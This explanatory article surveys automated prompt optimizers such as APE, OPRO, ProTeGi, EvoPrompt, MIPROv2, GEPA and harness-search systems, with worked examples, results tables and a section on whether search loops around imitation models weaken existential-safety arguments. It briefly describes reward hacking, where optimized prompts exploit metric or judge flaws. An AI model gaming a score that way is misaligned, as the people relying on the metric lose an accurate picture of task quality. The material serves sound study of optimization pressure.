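# Automated prompt optimizers as an outer search loop over a frozen language model

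## Frozen models, prompts and the search loop around them

A prompt optimizer is a program that searches for better instructions to give a language model. It starts from one instruction, obtains variations on it, runs the model with each variation on a set of tasks, scores the results and keeps whatever scores best. Only the instruction changes, and the model stays the same. The appeal is mostly practical. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a guide to one such tool from an open framework for programming with language models, notes that wording that suits one model can confuse another, and that people who learn a model's quirks by hand have to start over when the provider updates it.

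Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Sampling from those probabilities produces an answer, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the input text. The input text usually combines a standing prompt (instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples) with a particular case, such as one customer's email. Changing the prompt changes the probability distribution over answers to that email without changing any weights. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) traces this kind of control from early fill-in-the-blank phrasings and automatically generated trigger words to systematic searches over text. A model whose weights do not change during such a search is a *frozen model*. It is also called the *executor* when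 it is running a prompt being tested in the search.

### One small loop

Suppose a firm wants to sort its support emails into urgent and not urgent, and someone has labelled 50 old emails by hand. The search starts from a one-line seed instruction: "Decide whether this message is urgent." With that line in front of each email, the model agrees with the hand label on 34 of the 50. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

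1. The optimizer collects the 16 emails that the model got wrong and passes them, with the seed instruction, to a second language model, which writes five new instructions.
2. The first model labels all 50 emails under each of the five. It gets 33, 41, 36, 38 and 35 right.
3. The optimizer keeps the instruction that scored 41. This one happens to include a warning that a polite closing such as "at your earliest convenience" does not make a message urgent.
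4. The winner takes the seed's place. Its nine failures go to the second model, which writes five more instructions, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

After four rounds the firm has scored 21 instructions and paid for 1,050 labelled emails. It stores the best instruction and puts it in front of every new email.

A *candidate prompt* is any instruction that the loop might score. The *proposer* is the second model, which writes the candidates. Its *feedback* is the information it receives about earlier attempts, which is a list of failures in this case and a bare score or a written critique in others. The *metric* is the number of correct labels. A *rollout* is one email labelled under one candidate, together with its score. The selection rule is to keep the top scorer, which becomes the stored prompt. The *outer search loop* is the whole cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping.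 *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes the field in similar terms, treating prompt design as a search problem.

DSPy's *Tutorial* on structured extraction uses GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to label 200 messages to a facilities company by urgency, sentiment and applicable service categories. Each of the three seed instructions is one line long. The optimizer, GEPA, uses GPT-5, a much larger model, to propose new ones. In the first iteration GPT-5 wrote a long rubric for urgency, but GEPA discarded it because it scored the same as the one-line seed on a sample of three messages. GEPA accepted 21 new candidates over 39 iterations. The final urgency instruction is several hundred words long and includes a rule against reading urgency into polite phrases. On 68 messages not used in the search, the average score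 rose from 75.4% to 87.0%. The run took under an hour in August 2025.

Those 68 messages are a *held-out set*, test cases that neither the proposer nor the selection step has seen. The invented firm made a mistake by not having one. It picked the winning instruction because that instruction did well on those particular 50 emails, and some of that success may be luck. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It sends failures on a training set to the proposer, uses accuracy on a validation set to choose which rewrite to keep, and takes the final score from a separate test set.

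The proposer and the executor can also be the same model. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), GPT-5 writes ten candidate prompts for itself. The selected prompt tells the model to act as a principal investigator and work through five criteria. It differs greatly from the handwritten original but raised accuracy only from 57.7% to 59.0%, so a large change to a prompt may change accuracy only slightly.

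### Producing an answer and choosing the prompt

All of these cases involve two separate processes. In the inner process, the frozen model produces one answer: it receives the stored prompt and an email, and generates a label. This step does not use the metric, and the model need not have any representation of it. The outer loop uses scores from the metric to decide which candidate prompts to keep, and so chooses the prompt for all later answers.

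*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares a stored prompt with a single conversation in which a model repeatedly refines its own answer. Refinement that goes wrong may spoil one answer, while a bad instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of future answers. If the firm's winning instruction contains a rule that fits its 50 emails but fails on messages from hospitals, every hospital that writes in will be affected. But a stored prompt is text, so the firm can read it, compare it with last month's version and roll it back, none of which is easy to do with a change to the weights.

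### The metric as a proxy

What the firm presumably wants is for urgent problems to reach a person in time. What the loop receives is agreement with some labels. *Task quality* is the name for what the people who set up the loop want, whether or not anything measures it, and the metric is a proxy for it. Some notation, which follows Wahi, keeps the two apart:

- R(x, y) is the task quality of answer y to input x.
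- R̂(x, y), read "R-hat", is the score that the metric gives the same answer.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the frozen model gives answer y to input x under the seed prompt.
- πₚ(y | x) is the same probability under some other prompt p.

The optimizer then searches, within a fixed budget of rollouts, for the prompt p with the highest average R̂(x, y), where the inputs x come from the task and the answers y come from πₚ. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states the problem more broadly, letting the weights vary as well as the prompts, to compare prompt search with retraining. Prompt optimization is the special case in which the weights are frozen. In both versions, the optimizer's objective does not include R.

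The metric in DSPy's email run is sensible, but it has gaps that anyone can find by reading the code. It scores urgency as simply right or wrong, so calling a gas leak "low" lowers the score as much as calling a question about recycling "high". For the ten service categories, it counts how many the model correctly includes or leaves out. If a message belongs to one category and the model returns an empty list, the model still gets nine tenths of the category score.

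The gap is wider in DSPy's other example, which optimizes a haiku writer. The metric is a checklist that includes three lines, the right syllable counts, few adjectives, few articles and present tense. After optimization, the small GPT-5.4 nano scores 90.1%, up from 78.1%, while the full-size GPT-5.4 scores 82.4% without optimization, and the guide calls the small model the better of the two. It is better on R̂, but the checklist doesn't cover whether the poem is good, so the scores don't show whether the small model is also better on R, the actual quality of the haiku.

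A flawed metric can be harmless. Wahi gives the simplest case, in which R̂ equals R plus a constant. The scores are wrong, but their ranking is unchanged, so choosing by R̂ picks the same winners as choosing by R. A flaw causes harm only when it favours some behaviour over a better one and the search can find that behaviour. Raising the metric by exploiting its flaws instead of by doing the task better is usually called *reward hacking*. This is also a risk when the score comes from a *judge*, a second language model that grades the answers, because the judge may score answers higher for their vocabulary or length.

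### KL divergence and best-of-n

*Optimization pressure* is a loose term for how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring behaviour over what the model would otherwise do. Two standard ideas make the term more precise.

The first is *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one draws answers from the new distribution, takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new distribution than under the old one, and averages the results. TheGIven unit is nats for natural logarithms and bits for base 2. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL divergence as the average amount of evidence an output gives for the right answer when someone wonders which distribution it came from. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. For a prompt, the natural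 quantity is the divergence of πₚ from π₀ on each input, averaged over inputs.

The second is *best-of-n*: draw n answers from the model and return the one with the highest score. It involves no stored prompt and no retraining, which makes it a good yardstick for selection in its plainest form. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, work through the smallest possible case, a model with two equally likely outputs of which one scores 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n returns the low-scoring output only if all n draws come up that way, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Working out their formula for a few values of n gives:

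| Draws (n) | Chance of the high-scoring output | KL divergence in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The divergence can never exceed one bit (0.693 nats), a limit it approaches as the model comes to return the high-scoring output nearly every time. Going from ten draws to a thousand takes a hundred times as much computation but barely changes the divergence. Even in a case this small, the amount of searching doesn't measure how far the output distribution moves.

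The same arithmetic applies to a prompt. If an email is labelled "urgent" half the time under the seed prompt and 94% of the time under the winning instruction, the model's behaviour on that email has moved by 0.46 nats, however many candidates the loop tried. The length of the edit doesn't determine the size of the change either, since, as Wahi observes, one added line can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition can hardly change it.

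### Why a loop around an imitator matters for safety

Some arguments that advanced AI could be safe depend on the system being an *imitator*, a model that has learned to predict what human demonstrators would write or do. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, which training discourages. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that earn the most reward, whether or not its designers intended those actions.

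Prompting alone does not obviously undermine this. Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator prompted with the opening of a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. They reply that it would continue the story as a human author would, and that no human author knows a plan that would work.

Nothing in a model that only imitates people makes it pursue a higher score, but a search loop around it can still select for one. The loop keeps prompts that elicit less typical, higher-scoring behaviour and discards those under which the model imitates people faithfully but scores badly. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to think such behaviour exists. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator cannot rule out every action its demonstrators would never take, so it must assign some of those actions real probability, and an optimizer can then amplify them. However, their theorem and experiment concern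 reinforcement learning, and a prompt search can reach only behaviour that some text can elicit, so the result does not directly apply to prompt search. More reassuring formal results do not automatically apply either. For example, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that events unlikely under the demonstrator have bounded probability under the imitator.

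"Frozen" describes the model only during the search. Most language models deployed in 2026 were trained with reinforcement learning before anyone ran a prompt optimizer on them. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every cutting-edge model had been trained this way, with a KL penalty keeping it close to a purely predictive base model. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues described the practice as increasingly common. Such a model is not a pure imitator, so when it does something under an optimized prompt that no person would do, the cause may be the search loop, the earlier training, or both.

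That leaves three questions. How much pressure does a prompt search exert on a frozen model, compared with retraining it or sampling from it more often? Do the prompts it finds remain ordinary instructions, or do they become adversarial text that exploits the executor or the judge? Should the pressure be measured by how far the behaviour moved, by how many candidates the loop tried, or by something else?

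## How the optimizers propose, score and keep prompts

The firm's email loop gave the proposer a list of failures and kept one winner per round. Published optimizers change both choices, and they also vary how many candidates the proposer writes and how many tasks the executor runs to score each one. Most of the methods from 2022 to 2024 are no longer used as tools, but newer optimizers reuse their parts.

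### Writing many prompts and keeping the best

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which needs no seed instruction. The user supplies example inputs with their correct outputs, and a language model guesses what instruction could have produced those outputs. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical request. It describes a friend who received an instruction and some inputs, lists what the friend wrote for each, and leaves the model to complete the sentence "The instruction was". Given "cat, cats" and "box, boxes", the model might write "Make the word plural."

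The rest is filtering:

1. The proposer writes 50 instructions by default.
2. The executor tries each one on a small random part of the training examples. An instruction earns a point whenever the executor's output matches the correct one.
3. APE drops the low scorers and tests the survivors on new examples, and repeats this until only a few remain.
4. The executor runs those few on the whole training set, and APE returns the top scorer.

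Filtering in stages saves money because it drops bad candidates after a few rollouts and gives only promising ones an accurate score. Zhou and colleagues also tried a softer metric, the log probability that the executor assigns to the correct answer, which can distinguish two instructions even when both produce wrong answers. They kept simple matching because it agreed better with test accuracy.

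In APE's optional loop, a language model writes new instructions similar in meaning to those that survived a round of filtering, and the new instructions are then filtered too. The pool improved overall for about three rounds, but its best instruction tended to stay the same. Resampling had mostly replaced weak candidates, which makes little difference when APE returns only the top one. Zhou and colleagues left the loop off by default.

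With resampling off, APE is best-of-n sampling applied to instructions instead of answers. The proposer writes all 50 instructions before the executor scores any of them, so the metric doesn't affect what the proposer writes. Raising n from 4 to 128 kept improving test accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Some of this selection only removes off-topic instructions, which made up about half of the total on one of the harder tasks. Removing them creates hardly any pressure towards unusual behaviour.

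### Showing the proposer earlier scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, a method that uses the scores of earlier instructions to guide new proposals. At each step, OPRO sends the proposer a request containing the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, three training examples, and directions to write a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The proposer answers this request eight times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The executor tries the eight new instructions on a fixed sample of training problems, and OPRO adds them to the record with their scores. By default, OPRO runs for 200 steps and then returns the instruction with the highest score.

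In one run on grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the executor, the seed prompt "Let's solve the problem" got about 60.5% of the sampled problems right. The record included "Let's break it down!" at 71.3% by step 4 and "Let's do the math!" at 78.2% by step 6. The proposer took until step 107 to write "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%.

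The average score of OPRO's new proposals rose in jumps. Yang and colleagues explain that when a much better instruction appears, the proposer starts writing instructions like it. These push weaker ones off the list of 20, and some steps later all eight new proposals are better. The metric therefore affects both what the proposer writes and which candidate wins. In APE, by contrast, the fiftieth draft is on average no better than the first.

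A full run can produce 1,600 candidates. Testing each one on about 260 maths problems can take more than 400,000 rollouts in total. But this run made 17.7 points of its 19.7-point gain over the seed prompt with roughly the first 50 candidates.

Yang and colleagues have some evidence that the proposer uses the scores, rather than just copying the style of the instructions near the end of the list. It comes from a simpler problem, fitting a straight line to 50 points. The proposer received pairs of slope and intercept values with the error of each pair, but not the formula. It found the best pair after far fewer guesses than an exhaustive search would need. When the error fell as the recorded guesses went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to try (8, 4) next. But on route-planning problems with 50 stops, none of the three models found the shortest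 route, and a simple hand-written rule came closer than any of them.

Prompts can't be placed on such a number line, and similar wordings can score very differently. On the same maths test, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%, although it combines the other two. With this much variation, a proposer given only scores can't extrapolate far, and Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for drawing several proposals per step.

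### Written criticism as a direction

A score of 41 out of 50 doesn't show which nine failed or why. ProTeGi (Pryzant et al., 2023) adds a step before rewriting, in which a language model writes a criticism of the current prompt. *MemoHarness* (2026) summarizes the method as textual gradients with beam search.

In ordinary training, a gradient gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. ProTeGi imitates this in text. The executor runs the current prompt on some training examples, and a language model reads the prompt and the errors and describes what is wrong with the prompt. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) prints a similar request from another optimizer, PE2, for a reason why the prompt could have led to the mistakes. The request includes each question with the wrong prediction and the correct answer. For the firm's emails,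 the reason might be "The instruction treats any request for a reply as urgent." The proposer then edits the prompt to fix the problem.

The analogy between a criticism and a gradient is loose. A gradient is computed with calculus, and a small enough step against it reduces the error, whereas a criticism is a language model's guess about why the prompt failed. Because the guess may be wrong, the loop still has to score every edit.

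The optimizer selects prompts with beam search. It holds the top few prompts, say four, edits each into several new versions, scores them and keeps the best four. It therefore continues from the fourth-place prompt as well, while a *greedy* search always continues from the top scorer alone.

TextGrad (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems that call language models several times. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor and describe the system as a graph of function calls whose inputs and outputs receive written feedback, in a passage quoted in the online reading notes *Prompt Optimization*. Suppose one call summarizes an email and a second labels the summary. If the label is wrong because the summary left out a deadline, TextGrad turns criticism of the label into criticism of the summary, and then of the prompt that produced it. TextGrad's selection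 method is simpler than ProTeGi's, and Agrawal and colleagues describe TextGrad as greedy.

### Breeding a population

EvoPrompt, by Guo and colleagues, uses an evolutionary algorithm to propose prompts. It keeps a population of prompts and creates new ones from them with three operations, which Cui and colleagues describe. *Mutation* rewords one parent. *Crossover* combines parts of two parents, so "Treat safety hazards as urgent" and "Ignore polite closings" might produce one instruction with both rules. In the third operation, a language model uses the differences between prompts to write a new one. The executor scores the new prompts on a validation set, and the higher-scoring ones become parents.

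Here the scores influence the proposer only indirectly, by determining which prompts are kept as parents. The proposer receives the text of those prompts and recombines it, without the criticism that ProTeGi supplies or the list of scores that OPRO supplies.

Every optimizer described so far also relies on a second prompt, a fixed request that tells the proposer how to write candidates. Promptbreeder (Fernando and colleagues, 2023) searches over that request too. Each member of its population pairs a task prompt with a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting task prompts, and both evolve. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this improves the instructions that produce later candidates. If "make the prompt shorter" keeps producing weak candidates and "add a rule for the hardest case" keeps producing strong ones, the second instruction spreads through the population.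 *SePO* (2026) similarly treats the proposer as one more agent whose system prompt the search can improve. It describes existing methods as leaving that prompt hand-written and fixed, which is true of APE, OPRO and TextGrad but not of Promptbreeder.

### Compiling a program of prompts

DSPy, the framework behind the email and haiku runs, starts from a program instead of a prompt. The user declares *modules*, each a call to a language model with named inputs and outputs, and joins them with ordinary code. The user also writes a metric to score the final output. An optimizer then fills in the wording of the prompts, roughly as a compiler generates machine code that the programmer never reads.

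Early DSPy optimizers mostly searched for good worked examples. They ran the program on training inputs, kept the runs that satisfied the metric, and put them into the prompts as examples. This method, called *bootstrapping*, also supplies examples for intermediate modules, whose correct outputs nobody has written down.

MIPROv2, an optimizer by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2024), searches over instructions and examples together:

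1. It bootstraps several sets of worked examples for each module.
2. A language model writes several candidate instructions for each module. It can draw on patterns in the raw data as well as on successful examples.
3. The optimizer picks one instruction and one example set for every module, runs the program with that combination and records the score.
4. It updates a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model of which choices tend to go with high scores, and uses it to pick the next combination.
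5. After a set number of trials, the most promising combinations go through validation, and the best one becomes the program's prompts.

Step 4 is necessary because there are too many combinations to test them all. In Agrawal and colleagues' setup, MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 example sets, which gives 324 pairings for a single module. A program with three modules, like the email one, has about 34 million combinations. The surrogate initially gives every choice equal weight, and after each trial it shifts weight towards the choices that appear often among the high scorers. Agrawal and colleagues report runs of between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts.

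Scores have a narrower influence here than in OPRO, because the proposer writes every instruction before the trials begin and the optimizer uses the scores only to choose how to combine them. The 34 million possible combinations draw on only 18 instructions per module, and the results of the trials cannot add new ones.

### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses a population, written criticism and a validation set, all also found in earlier optimizers. It differs from them in how much text the proposer receives and how the optimizer picks the next parent.

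The user provides a program with seed prompts, a training set, a metric and a budget of rollouts. There is also a *feedback function*, which returns the score of a rollout together with any text that explains it. The search splits the training tasks into a feedback set, which the proposer learns from, and a validation set. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Put the seed program in the pool and score it on every validation task.
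2. Choose a parent from the pool with the Pareto rule below.
3. Choose one module of the parent to change, taking the modules in turn.
4. Draw a *minibatch* (three tasks in the experiments) from the feedback set. Run the parent on it, and save the reasoning, tool calls, outputs, scores and feedback text.
5. Give the proposer all of this, together with the module's current prompt, and have it write a new prompt.
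6. Run the changed program, the child, on the same three tasks. If its average score is not higher than the parent's, discard it and return to step 2.
7. If it is higher, score the child on every validation task and add it to the pool, with a record of its parent.
8. When the budget runs out, return the program with the highest average validation score.

The feedback in step 4 depends on the task and includes details that a single score would omit. For questions that require several documents, the feedback function lists the documents the program has not yet retrieved. For instruction-following tasks, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it missed. For code, it can pass on the compiler's error messages.

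The short request in step 5 is for the proposer to infer a detailed description of the task and write down any niche facts about the domain, because the executor may not have them later. The proposer should also include any general strategy that seems to have worked. This request helps explain why the urgency instruction in DSPy's email run grew so long.

#### Choosing the next parent

A candidate is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other candidate matches it on every task and beats it on at least one. In its parent selection, GEPA applies this to individual validation tasks. Suppose the firm has three candidate prompts and five validation emails, of which the last two come from hospitals (the results are invented):

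| Candidate | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Email 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |

For each email, GEPA lists the candidates with the best score so far. A and B tie for best on emails 1 and 2, A alone is best on email 3, and C alone is best on emails 4 and 5. GEPA then rules out B as a parent because A scores at least as well on every email. A leads on three emails and C on two, so A becomes the next parent with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5. *AdaGEPA* (2026) restates the rule and notes that candidates ruled out as parents stay in the pool.

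A greedy search would pick A every time and never build on C, the only prompt that handles hospitals. GEPA still uses the average to choose the final prompt, so if the budget ran out now, it would return A, and C would have contributed nothing to the stored prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule, Pareto sampling, against two older ones, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. On four tasks, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, averaged 48.84 without optimization. Pareto sampling raised that average by 12.44 points, the greedy rule by 6.05 and a beam of four by 5.11. The greedy rule may do worse because it gets stuck. In the example search tree they show, it found one improvement early and then used the rest of its budget without improving on it.

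This is good evidence that the selection rule matters, but the comparison covers one model and gives a single score per task for each rule, with no spread across repeated runs. The gap between Pareto sampling and the greedy rule was largest on a benchmark of unusual formatting constraints, where the greedy search's prompt scored below the seed prompt (30.44 against 36.90). Part of the Pareto rule's advantage may therefore come from avoiding prompts that fit the validation tasks but fail on new ones.

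#### The three-task gate

Step 6 takes little compute, but its result is noisy. Suppose a rewrite changes nothing that matters, and parent and child each have an even chance of solving any given task. The child will still beat the parent on three tasks, and so pass the gate, about 34% of the time (both solve the same number with probability 20/64, and the child wins half of the remaining cases).

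*Beneath the Surface* (2026), which examines GEPA on coding agents, points out that GEPA applies no second test of improvement once the child has its validation scores. A child that beat its parent on three tasks joins the pool even if its validation average is lower. It can then become a parent only if it leads on some validation task, and it can become the output only if it has the best average. A-Evolve, another optimizer in the same study, tests for improvement later and on different tasks from those that prompted the edit. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), SkillOpt similarly accepts an edited version only if it beats the best score so far on a separate selection set, and it limits how many additions, deletions and replacements the proposer may make in one step. This acceptance test is stricter than GEPA's, but it loses the prompts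 that do best only on certain tasks, which GEPA's pool keeps.

#### Merging, and where the budget goes

GEPA can also combine two candidates without calling the proposer. Suppose one line of descent has improved the email program's urgency prompt and another its sentiment prompt. If the two candidates share an ancestor and neither scores below it, a merge can take the urgency prompt from one and the sentiment prompt from the other. If both lines have changed the same module, the merge takes the higher-scoring candidate's version. The experiments allowed at most five merges per run. Merging helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly and hurt Qwen3 8B, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to when the merges happened and how much of the budget they used.

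GEPA writes few prompts, calling its proposer only 17 to 92 times per run across six tasks and two models. On a fact-checking task with Qwen3 8B, it made 50 proposer calls in a run of around 7,000 rollouts. Most of the rollouts are used for validation, which helps to choose among candidates but gives the proposer no feedback.

Several 2026 variants try to reduce this overhead. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) generates proposals for several parents at once and runs 20 full validations, versus 30 in its GEPA comparison. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) also generates proposals in parallel, which cuts waiting time by a factor of about three to four. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) uses a related search to study which rollouts to give the proposer. At each step, its proposer generates five children per parent, each from a different group of three examples, and the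 search scores each child on its own group. The highest scorer among those that improved on the parent goes on to full scoring. Since the groups differ, a child can win partly because its three examples were easy.

### Searching over code and memory

Much of the work in 2026 searches over the *harness* (or scaffold), the code that builds a model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory, rather than over the prompt alone. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines the problem as finding the harness H with the highest average score J(M, H) for a fixed model M. This is the same problem as prompt search, with a program in place of the prompt. Because the harness includes the prompt, harness search can reach any prompt that prompt search could, and it can also change the rest of the code.

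*Meta-Harness* (2026) leaves most of the search to its proposer, a coding agent (a language model that can run developer tools and edit code). The agent has a folder containing the code, scores and execution records of earlier candidates, and decides which files to open before it writes a new harness. The design deliberately omits a beam and a Pareto rule and leaves diagnosis to the agent, so that the search can improve as coding agents do. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) takes a similar approach. A single agent runs the whole optimization, writes scripts to analyse failures and maintains a file of lessons that it rereads as it goes.

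Such designs make it harder to count how many candidates the optimizer chose from. For APE, the settings give n. An agent that reads old results, abandons some ideas without testing them and runs others twice has no fixed n, and its rule for continuing or stopping exists only in its reasoning. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, an outer program around the optimizing agent that saves a snapshot of every version, controls the evaluation budget and records execution traces. This log makes it possible to establish afterwards at least how many versions the agent scored.

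A harness can also change how the frozen model produces each answer. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a language model trained for machine-learning engineering. In one test, this model rewrites the Python code around a fixed GPT-4.1 nano that solves competition maths problems. The starting code sends one query per problem, and the optimizer may add up to ten calls, along with checking and voting. After supervised fine-tuning, MLExpert produced code that averages 3.51 calls per problem. After further reinforcement learning, it produced a more accurate version that averages 8.40.

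That blurs the line between producing an answer and selecting by score, which stays fairly clear in prompt search. A scaffold that generates several answers and takes a vote is selecting among them every time it runs, so the outer search has added a second, smaller selection step inside the product. An audit that counted only the candidates in the outer loop would miss it. The solver is frozen in these tests, but the proposer's developers trained it partly for this job.

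Other systems search over memory. In *AutoMem* (2026), a language model reviews recordings of an agent playing exploration games, then rewrites the agent's code, its prompts and the layout of its note files. The final version was the fifth revision for Crafter and the second for NetHack. After the revisions, the agent's notes grew by 6 characters per step instead of 138, and its progress in Crafter nearly doubled. So a few accepted changes can alter behaviour a great deal when each one can modify code. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives the optimizer itself a memory, which stores strategies that worked and signals from failures. The optimizer retrieves these to build prompts for new tasks. Selection on one task therefore carries over into the next, and a count that restarts at zero for the new task would leave out that earlier selection.

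*HarnessCompass* (2026) instead restricts the proposer to edits that don't depend on the particular tasks, so that they are more likely to carry over to other tasks. It also optimizes different kinds of component separately, then combines the edits it keeps.

Some optimizers change the metric instead. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari) does not need labelled answers. A language model compares two outputs against criteria the user writes in ordinary language, picks the better one and gives feedback to the proposer. Because the same model does the scoring and writes the feedback, any bias it has toward a certain style affects both.

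### Features that set the pressure

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts prompt optimizers by the form and richness of the signal they learn from. A proposer with more information needs fewer attempts. OPRO's default settings allow 1,600 candidates, while GEPA's runs proposed fewer than 100. Each GEPA proposal starts from a record of what went wrong, which replaces some of the trial and error that OPRO relies on, so the roughly sixteenfold difference in candidates doesn't imply an equal difference in how hard the two methods select. The table therefore lists the information the proposer receives beside the number of candidates.

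| Optimizer | Candidates in a run | What the proposer receives | Do proposals depend on earlier scores? | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 50 by default | Inputs with correct outputs | No, unless resampling is on | Staged filter, then the top scorer |
| OPRO | Up to 1,600 | The 20 best prompts with one score each, and three examples | Yes | The top 20 stay in the request; the top scorer is the output |
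| ProTeGi | Depends on beam width and rounds | Individual failures and a written criticism | Yes | The top few survive each round |
| TextGrad | Depends on the number of steps | Written criticism, passed back through the program | Yes | Greedy |
| EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder | Depends on population size and generations | The text of parent prompts; in Promptbreeder also an evolving mutation prompt | Only through which parents survive | Higher scorers become parents |
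| MIPROv2 | 18 instructions and 18 example sets per module, in many combinations | Successful examples and patterns in the data | The texts do not; the choice of combinations does | Surrogate model, then validation |
| GEPA | 17 to 92 proposals in published runs | Traces, scores and feedback text for three tasks | Yes | Must beat the parent on the minibatch; Pareto sampling of parents; best validation average is the output |
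| Meta-Harness | Depends on the run | Access to earlier code, scores and traces | Yes | The agent decides what to build on; validation score picks the output |

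## How much the search gains, compared with retraining and with plain sampling

A GEPA run generates fewer than a hundred prompts but uses thousands of rollouts to score them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. A developer with access to the model's weights could use the rollouts to retrain it instead, and a developer without it could sample a batch of prompts or answers and keep the best one.

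### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's score with the group average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051.

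| Task | Seed prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests while protecting privacy) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
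| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.62 points on average and GRPO gained 3.68. Nearly all of the difference comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching for documents. On the other four, GEPA led by an average of only 0.65 points. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, 38.0 to 32.0, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gap is less than two problems.

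Training with GRPO for 24,000 rollouts helped surprisingly little. It raised HotpotQA by one point and left IFBench slightly below its starting score. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That choice probably doesn't explain the weak results, since they report a similar result with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Different training settings or a longer run might still have helped. They say recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so although the comparison is good evidence about small budgets, it is weak evidence about what retraining can eventually reach.

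The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) ran Qwen3 8B on the same benchmarks and got 47.33 on AIME-2025 without optimization. That is 20 points above the starting score in the table and 9 points above the score after GRPO training. GEPA then raised Chen's score to 59.33. The differences between the two set-ups therefore changed the score on this task by more than either optimizer did in the original comparison.

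### Counting the rollouts

GEPA spends most of its rollouts on validation. Counting only training rollouts, it needed between 79 and 737 to reach its best results. On four tasks, it matched GRPO's best validation score after 102, 32, 6 and 179 training rollouts. Six rollouts cover a single rewrite, three for the parent prompt and three for the child, so one rewrite was enough to match GRPO on that task.

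These figures show how few examples the proposer needs, but they exclude validation, where most of the selection happens. When validation rollouts are included, GEPA needed 243 to 1,179 rollouts to match GRPO's best validation scores.

Agrawal and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" than GRPO corresponds to IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts without finding a better one. The full budget is the fairer number for planning a run, because nobody could have known at rollout 678 that further search wouldn't help. Averaged over the six tasks, GEPA's full budget is about a sixth of GRPO's.

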